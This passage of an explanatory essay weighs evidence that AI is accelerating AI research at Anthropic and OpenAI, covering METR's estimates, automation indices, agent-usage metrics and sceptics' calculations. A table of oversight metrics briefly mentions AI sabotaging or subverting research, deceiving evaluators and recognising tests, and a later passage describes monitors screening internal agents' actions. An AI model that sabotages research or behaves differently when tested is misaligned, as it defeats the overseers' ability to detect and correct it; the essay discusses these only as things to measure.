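The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The scores also depend on an assumption about how the difficulty of test problems is distributed. An improvement from 90 to 95 percent on a benchmark is a small gain in capability if the remaining problems are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. The best recent models score near the maximum on many benchmarks, so this assumption affects the later slope most.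 When METR varied it, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR therefore bases its overall judgement of "about twice" on more than the AECI. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, although staff reports of their own productivity are hard to interpret. Most of the other supporting evidence is redacted.

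### Why unreleased models changed the estimate

A slope can also rise because of a single jump. Suppose a company improves by 14 points a year and finishes a model every three months. One discovery adds 6 points to the model finished halfway through the year and to every later one, but doesn't change the pace of improvement. A line fitted to the year's five models, counting one at each end, has a slope of about 21 points a year, so the ratio of the measured slope to the underlying pace is 1.5. If the company continues at the same pace for another year, the ratio over both years falls to 1.2.

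In the spring of 2026, someone who saw only the public data on Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could reasonably have thought that Anthropic had made one unusually good model and that its underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend, or about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, released later, scored lower than Mythos and was only about one point above the trend.

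METR also looked at three later models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, they should have fallen back towards a line parallel to the old trend. According to thezvi, they did not, and he thinks this rules out a single jump. METR concluded only that, with the newer models, a lasting change in the trend was more plausible than a one-time jump.

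Including unreleased models can also exaggerate the acceleration. If the earlier models have public release dates and the later ones have internal dates, the later ones appear to arrive sooner. Brinsa reports that a useful date in METR's data was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Using this date puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Anthropic had already estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models. The newer models thus changed the estimate only modestly, well within its confidence interval, and had more effect on the shape of the curve.

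The company's August risk report is harder to fit into this sequence. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa reports that METR used the private data to calculate 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

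| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| One leading indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's AECI estimates under other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
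| METR's AECI estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

These estimates share much of the same data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than eight independent measurements would be.

### From acceleration to cause

METR confidently rules out training compute, the most familiar cause of faster progress, but several other possible causes remain, including hiring, better data, and discoveries that would have happened without AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them.

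METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share then grew. By October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. AI's effect comes mainly from assisting human researchers, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

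The 80 percent applies to the increase in speed, not to all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the gain is 0.9, of which AI accounts for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18. Without AI's added contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. The baseline years already included some help from AI, so this isn't the pace of a laboratory with no AI. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's range of accelerations and two possible values of AI's share.

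| Measured acceleration | Pace without AI's added contribution, if AI caused half the gain | If AI caused 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In the lower left of the table, other causes alone would have doubled Anthropic's pace. The case for a feedback loop therefore depends as much on what caused the acceleration as on how large it was, and there is less public evidence for the cause than for the size.

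As AI's share of the gain rose, the other causes must have contributed less if the overall pace held steady. Suppose they produced half of a 0.9 gain in late 2025, or 0.45. If AI's share then rose to 80 percent, their contribution fell to 0.18. That would make sense if they were mostly one-off discoveries whose effect faded. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes a similar view, that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration but AI is probably the main reason it has continued. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

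Cotra also works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double a company's overall pace. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 plus 1.5 is 2. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

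Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and AI raises only labour, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. This gives a four- to ninefold uplift. Cotra raises it to about tenfold because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. The calculation does show that the doubling would require a large gain in labour. If the actual uplift is much smaller than tenfold, METR's estimate is too high, AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or AI helps in ways that this simple model omits.

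### Disputes over the evidence

The redactions in the report prevent outsiders from examining METR's analysis of the bottlenecks or its main reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the evidence it saw often allowed several interpretations and that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

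Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other laboratories go faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress and its position under its safety policy "in the coming weeks".

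McCandlish's argument is a reason to withhold technical methods. It less clearly justifies withholding all the evidence on AI's share of the gain, since Anthropic could presumably present some of it as totals or ranges. METR's conclusion still has some value despite the redactions. METR's staff controlled their own methods and conclusions, and according to thezvi they had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When sceptical evaluators change their minds after seeing private data, that is some evidence about the data, though much weaker than the data itself.

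A second dispute concerns the baseline. A ratio of 1.9 can come from unusually fast progress after October 2025 or unusually slow progress before it. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

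Catching up could also explain part of the gap. A company that starts behind the leaders and then overtakes them improves faster than the frontier does, even if AI contributes equally to everyone's research. A slow baseline would explain the whole difference between 1.9 and 1.4 if Anthropic's normal pace were about 36 percent higher than the measured baseline. That would still leave an acceleration of 1.4, which would require much less help from AI. In Cotra's model, with algorithms supplying half of the old pace, an overall gain of 1.4 requires algorithms to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers to become about three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

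METR's 1.4 figure also covers only one company, Anthropic. Anthropic may have been quicker than others to use AI in its research, in which case the rest of the industry could follow. It may also have made discoveries that its competitors had already made. METR can't distinguish between these possibilities without similar access to other laboratories.

The AECI also measures a narrow kind of progress. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Companies can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America notes that this training is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In METR's later tests, models were worse than humans at scoring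 philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes this objection further. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of task that AI could manage at an 80 percent success rate in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than those trends implied. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's finding.

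METR has also observed, in remarks reprinted by uncutnews.ch, that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Even a gain confined to well-specified tasks could speed up AI research, since writing code and running experiments mostly consist of such tasks. It would help less with choosing experiments, which could become a bottleneck as the other work gets faster.

Another concern is that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, a sale it has since completed. Evidence that its models were improving twice as fast could have attracted investors, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public would see. McCandlish replied that the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. METR thought the public version of its August report understated the acceleration, which counts against the suspicion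 of exaggeration. Anthropic also had reasons to avoid a high figure. It warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own policy threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

METR depends on donations and on the continued cooperation of AI companies, so it isn't fully independent, but it has criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disputed the company's handling of the early-warning threshold.

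### Acceleration while inputs are still growing

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. Anthropic was also hiring, and its researchers were using chips for experiments and AI agents. The finding therefore doesn't show that progress would continue at its new pace if those inputs were held fixed, let alone that it would keep accelerating.

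On Cotra's assumptions, growth in training compute supplied between a third and a half of the old pace, and it still supplies that amount now. Stopping that growth would immediately reduce Anthropic's pace from 2 times the old rate to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. The remaining progress would come from algorithms, which get harder to improve, so whether it then slowed would depend on how quickly better AI raised research effort.

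A one-time gain in productivity could also account for much of the doubling. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then gave no further help, while outside inputs kept growing as before. With labour and experimental compute weighted equally, research effort would rise by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. If the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, algorithmic efficiency would eventually be 3.2 times what it would have been without AI's help. At their conversion rate, that adds about 7.5 index points, after which growth returns to its old pace. METR's estimate implies roughly 12 extra points over the year, so this gain could eventually account for about 60 percent of them, or all of them if the return were 1.6.

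Cotra also argues that over the year ahead, AI's uplift has to keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace, because human staff and compute are growing at about their old rates while ideas are becoming harder to find. She expects the uplift to increase as models improve. She warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but that depends on the acceleration compounding in this way, and a single change in slope cannot establish that it will.

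Evidence that the growth rate had risen a second time would be more informative, especially if compute and hiring had not sped up. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months and warns that it may have given them too little weight. It also sees the lack of visible bottlenecks as a reason to take the risk of faster acceleration seriously. But a laboratory can avoid a compute shortage for a year by continuing to buy chips, so even if a forecast of no bottleneck proved correct, we would not know what would happen if the purchases stopped.

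## The view that the share of research done by AI is the sign

Some companies and researchers want to track AI's share of research because capability scores don't show whether a laboratory's progress would continue if it stopped hiring people and buying chips. Work records may be more useful, since they show whether people or AI did the research.

Companies can measure the share of research done by AI every week, since AI agents leave logs, whereas a capability index gets a new score only when a company finishes a model. The share should also change before the index does. If agents take over debugging in March, researchers can run more experiments in the spring, and the results will be used in a model that finishes training in the summer.

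The share also matters for the fixed-input test, because once AI can do everything human researchers do, a hiring freeze no longer limits the research. I. J. Good's argument starts from the same point, with a machine that can design its successor. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in this strict sense. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company intends its measurements to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor fully autonomously.

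### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They argue that existing data come mostly from benchmarks, which focus on software engineering and provide little information about what happens inside a company. Some metrics concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research.

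| Subject | Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Scores on tests of research tasks | AI is getting closer to being able to do the work | Tests are tidier than real research, and models may have seen the answers in training |
| | Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | People add little if AI alone does best | Results depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
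| What AI does | Staff surveys | Which tasks and teams AI speeds up | People misjudge their gains and forget tasks they no longer do |
| | AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | AI is starting to direct research | Staff may play down AI's role, and its decisions may be poor |
| | Researchers' time, logged by software | People are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Hours don't measure output or mental effort |
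| | Actions AI may take without approval | The company trusts AI with bigger steps | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Where resources go | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Fewer people can do the work, or the best users of AI are pulling ahead | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| | Division of compute among uses | The company's own agents are doing more | Efficiency gains and customer demand also change the division |
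| | Compute's share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Larger training runs and dearer chips have the same effect |
| What research yields | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Algorithms or data are improving faster | The figure doesn't identify the cause |
| How well people oversee it | Staged sabotage by AI | Whether monitoring would catch it | AI may behave differently when nobody has told it to misbehave |
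| | Tests for deception and similar behaviour | AI's work needs more checking | Models can recognise a test |
| | Defects in AI's work | Review is falling behind | Companies define defects differently and miss some |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | AI's work needs more checking | Nobody can count undetected attempts |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because each misses different things. For example, a laboratory may use more compute on its own agents simply because it is growing. But if that compute also rises relative to the compute used for customers, automation is a more likely explanation.

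Most of these metrics would change before capability does, but only after the automation has happened. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time the metrics look worrying, there may be little time left to intervene. Tests of research ability give an earlier but less precise warning. One such test, CORE-Bench, requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Yet Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research work in February 2026.

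### Anthropic's automation index

That figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype the company introduced in September 2026. It rates research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that an AL5 system would independently find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

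By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, and AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent. The difference, about two-thirds of the work, was at AL3, where people still gave close direction. None of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses that the company used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and documents. The headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", because so much of the work lies just below it. If the models moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the figure would rise by more than six points. An error of that size couldn't explain a rise from under 1 to 26 percent, but it could easily distort the change from one month to the next.

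AI's share of research can also grow without AI replacing anyone. Suppose people complete 100 tasks a month, and then agents add 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 26 percent of the tasks, but people still do 100. The share is the same whether the added tasks are valuable experiments or a waste of computing power.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that automation moves before capability. METR dates the acceleration in Anthropic's capability scores to October 2025, four months before the February reading. Most likely, either causes other than AI started the acceleration, as METR thinks, or AI sped up people's work well before it led any of it. In either case, someone who watched only the AL4 share would have noticed the change late.

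Anthropic also reported that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. AI therefore also does most of the checking of AI's research, not counting researchers' reviews of their own agents' work.

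### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The milestone describes what a system can do, whereas Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

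By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time. The ratio measures time, so it doesn't show that AI did three-quarters of the research. An hour counts the same whether the agent solves a problem or gets nowhere. The ratio could also understate AI's contribution, since agents often finish a task several times faster than a person.

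The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but these figures provide some of the data that Cunningham and colleagues requested.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the tasks that make up AI research. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating findings. Output rose in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, and technical help and the monitoring of runs also grew notably. Fewer people came to the office hours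 of several teams that used to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence that people still make the important choices. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a project may take one paragraph, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if people delegated a lot of it. The survey of major decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would measure AI's role in planning more directly.

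Longer tasks still needed human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, excluding unclear cases. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the latest six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, but it involves longer tasks that take a few days. Tracking this intervention rate, ideally month by month, would help show when people are no longer needed.

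OpenAI cautions that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these figures. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, for instance, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

### The share of code written by AI

AI's share of code is easier to measure than its share of research. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80 percent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while the headline of The Decoder's report put the share at over 90 percent. The company's August risk report was vaguer, attributing to Claude a "large majority" of the code merged into production, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). At Google, AI generated half of new code, a figure that Chan and colleagues take from its parent company's earnings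 call for the last quarter of 2025.

Google writes code for many products besides AI models, and the two companies may count differently, so the gap between Anthropic and Google doesn't show that Anthropic is closer to automating its research. AI can also write most of the code without doing most of the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

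### From share to speed

Anthropic calls the review problem an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it m times as fast as people did, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/m)

times as fast. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that people do the rest at their old speed.

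| Share of the work AI takes over | Overall speed if AI is five times as fast | Overall speed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.8 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 5 times | No limit |

If AI is very fast, automating the last few percent of research matters more than automating everything before it. Chan and colleagues warn that a laboratory could automate nearly all of its research while one human task, such as setting the direction, held back the rest. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but would barely change the metrics. The number of researchers could also be misleading, because people become more valuable while some tasks still require them. A laboratory might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing researchers.

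People assisted by AI can also work much faster before AI runs anything alone. Suppose the shares are close to Anthropic's, and AI saves people 90 percent of their time on the 26 percent of work it leads, half on the 64 percent where it collaborates, and none on the rest. The research then takes 45 percent of the human time it used to, so the same staff could do 2.2 times as much. More of the saving comes from the collaborative work than from the work AI leads. The savings are invented, but the example shows why the AL4 share alone is a poor guide to speed.

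Research can accelerate greatly without full automation. METR estimated a doubled pace for October, though in August Claude had not been fully autonomous in any measured area of research. Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Full automation isn't sufficient either, because ideas may become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do research twice as fast. If the next doubling requires four times as much research as the last, it will take twice as long. If it requires only 1.5 times as much, it will take a quarter less time. Progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second, even though AI's share of research is 100 percent in both.

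Even a laboratory with no human researchers would still need chips from outside. The network-adjusted capital share, a measure Chan and colleagues mention, comes closer to the fixed-input test. It measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including the mines and factories behind the chips. Removing human labour from the whole supply chain is far harder than automating a laboratory, and it could happen without growth accelerating.

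### Checking the companies' figures

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates the risk of concentrating on full automation. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR objected in its May review that this argument left out the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

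METR also found that the staff survey in the February report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, more finely graded answers and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

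Coarse survey questions are a particular problem because they can miss a large speed-up. In a survey for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. Someone whose work had become twice as fast could truthfully answer no. Asking for a number doesn't solve this, because people may not know how much AI helps them. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed the figure and guessed, with low confidence, that the true speed-up of their labour was about 1.55-fold.

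The companies' figures are also hard to compare, because none can be converted into another. Anthropic publishes the share of work at each level of automation, OpenAI publishes running time and intervention rates, and Google publishes a share of code. Epoch AI's task list could give the companies a common vocabulary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already draw on Epoch's work. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the list alone isn't enough to monitor or forecast automation.

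All these numbers come from the companies themselves, which have incentives both to overstate and to understate them. A high figure may impress investors and recruits, but Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as these. The evaluators could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings, and use the same rules at other laboratories that agreed to take part.

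## The view that no self-sustaining growth is in sight

Sceptics accept that AI now does much of the work in AI laboratories. Some argue that the resulting feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. Others argue that the question is badly posed, because people and companies design, pay for and steer the process that supposedly improves itself. Better measurements could settle how strong the loop is, but not whether those people and companies count as part of it.

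### Naam's calculation

The futurist Ramez Naam has made one of the most detailed cases that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. In a September 2026 guest post for the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, and to do research without human help at some point. But he thinks returns diminish at every step, so even fully automated research would not make progress self-sustaining without a major conceptual breakthrough.

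Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, an October sequel, he recalls that each researcher's token use had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran had grown only 1.6-fold. He calls the calibration based on these figures tentative.

These two figures are enough to reproduce his range, though his own formula may contain other terms. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.6 by that of 124 gives an elasticity of about 0.1, so one percent more tokens went with 0.1 percent more experiments. Suppose that experiments measure research effort, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips produce twice as many tokens. The condition for self-sustaining growth is then

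return to research × 0.1 > 1

| Return to research | Left side of the condition | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 7 times |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5 times |

If the return on research effort is 1, that effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the number of tokens would increase research effort by only about 7 percent.

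The number of experiments is a crude measure. Agents may have helped researchers choose better experiments, which the count would miss. But OpenAI also had more computing power, so agents may not have caused all of the 1.6-fold rise. A shortage of chips could have kept researchers from testing the agents' ideas, but that would not make the low elasticity misleading, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would face the same shortage.

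OpenAI's later survey allows a rough check on Naam's figure. OpenAI reports that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of team headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of team compute. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its staff is as good as a full team without them, the agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in staff. With salaries at a third of research costs, the headcount answer implies about a 1.2-fold rise in research effort, and the compute answer about a 1.3-fold rise. These estimates rest on opinions about an imaginary trade, but they are closer to Naam's modest figure than to the large gains that staff report in their own output.

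### Why the economists found a smaller gap

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each index point brings 9 percent more research effort, and growth would become self-sustaining at 15 percent, so the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. They started from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported, while Naam started from experiments. If research effort had instead risen 1.6-fold over the same 16 index points, their formula would give a shortfall of a factor of about 5, at the lower end of Naam's range. If the 1.6-fold rise had taken only 8 points, the factor would be 2.6.

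Both estimates already put the loop below the threshold. Most of the disagreement between them is about how much total research output rises when models improve, and a good measurement of that would probably bring them close together.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about the loop's strength, arguing from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Naam objects to what such models assume about adding researchers. In the illustrative model by Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that, at a given level of software, doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times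 as fast.

Naam's figures come from OpenAI, where people still set priorities and rescued agents that got stuck. Adding tokens achieves little if the agents are waiting for a person. Full automation would remove that delay, so the figures can't refute a model of full automation. But Forethought can't assume that automation would also end the need for chips and new ideas.

### What a million agents would add

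In the October sequel, Naam asks whether running many agents at once could make up for a weak loop. OpenAI had recently announced that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam agrees that parallel agents solve many problems faster, but he doubts that they solve much harder problems than a few agents could. He says that in the clearest experiments with larger teams, the gains level off quickly.

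Naam ranks diminishing returns by how much input it takes to double output. If output grows as the square root of input, doubling it takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.5, it takes 1,024 times the input. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each doubling of input adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam argues that logarithmic returns to more AI researchers can't sustain the loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

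An example shows why, and why the early data could mislead. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 10 percent more research than the one before. Research output starts at 1 and gains 0.2 whenever the number of agents doubles. After six doublings, the next one takes about 20 percent less time than the first did. After fifteen, the next one takes slightly more time than the first, and after twenty, about 35 percent more. The loop speeds up for a while and then slows down with no change in the rules, so a year or two of acceleration would not refute Naam.

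Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a similar decline, in which adding compute and agents produces more loss and repetition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, disagrees. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and that its results are just as easy to check. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. Naam would reply that the amount of work is the wrong measure. Tokens at OpenAI have already increased 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose far less.

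### Tasks that take people fifteen minutes

Naam also doubts that AI is close to doing research alone. OpenAI's September data showed that its models completed, without help, 86 percent of tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that from January to July, the models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. The result for July alone was similar, so he saw little progress.

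Benchmarks had suggested that models could complete tasks much longer than OpenAI's 15 minutes. METR estimated an 80 percent time horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five index points double the time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol should manage about 4 hours (16 times OpenAI's figure) and GPT-6 Astra about 11 hours (44 times). The scenario *AI 2027* had also forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, but thinks the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

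OpenAI's later data weaken the claim that progress was flat. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents finished alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that takes people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that takes four to eight. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If researchers kept giving them similar work, the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months.

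Even after this correction, a gap remains between benchmarks and real work. An agent that fails at more than half of two- to four-hour tasks can't carry out a research project lasting months. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

### Discoveries outside the laboratories

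If AI were greatly speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for changes of slope in public records in January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

| Series | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
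| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Ben Green's list of 100 open problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 3 solved wholly or partly, 2 of them by AI or with its help |
| Speed of Gurobi, an optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent | No annual release yet |
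| Strength of Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No visible change |

METR concludes that progress has accelerated sharply in finding security flaws, somewhat in mathematics and not clearly in algorithms. Even in security, the totals may exaggerate AI's effect. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws carried any mark of AI involvement, and people may have spent more on looking for flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of all disclosed flaws grew by 45 percent. According to METR's source for those two figures, exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

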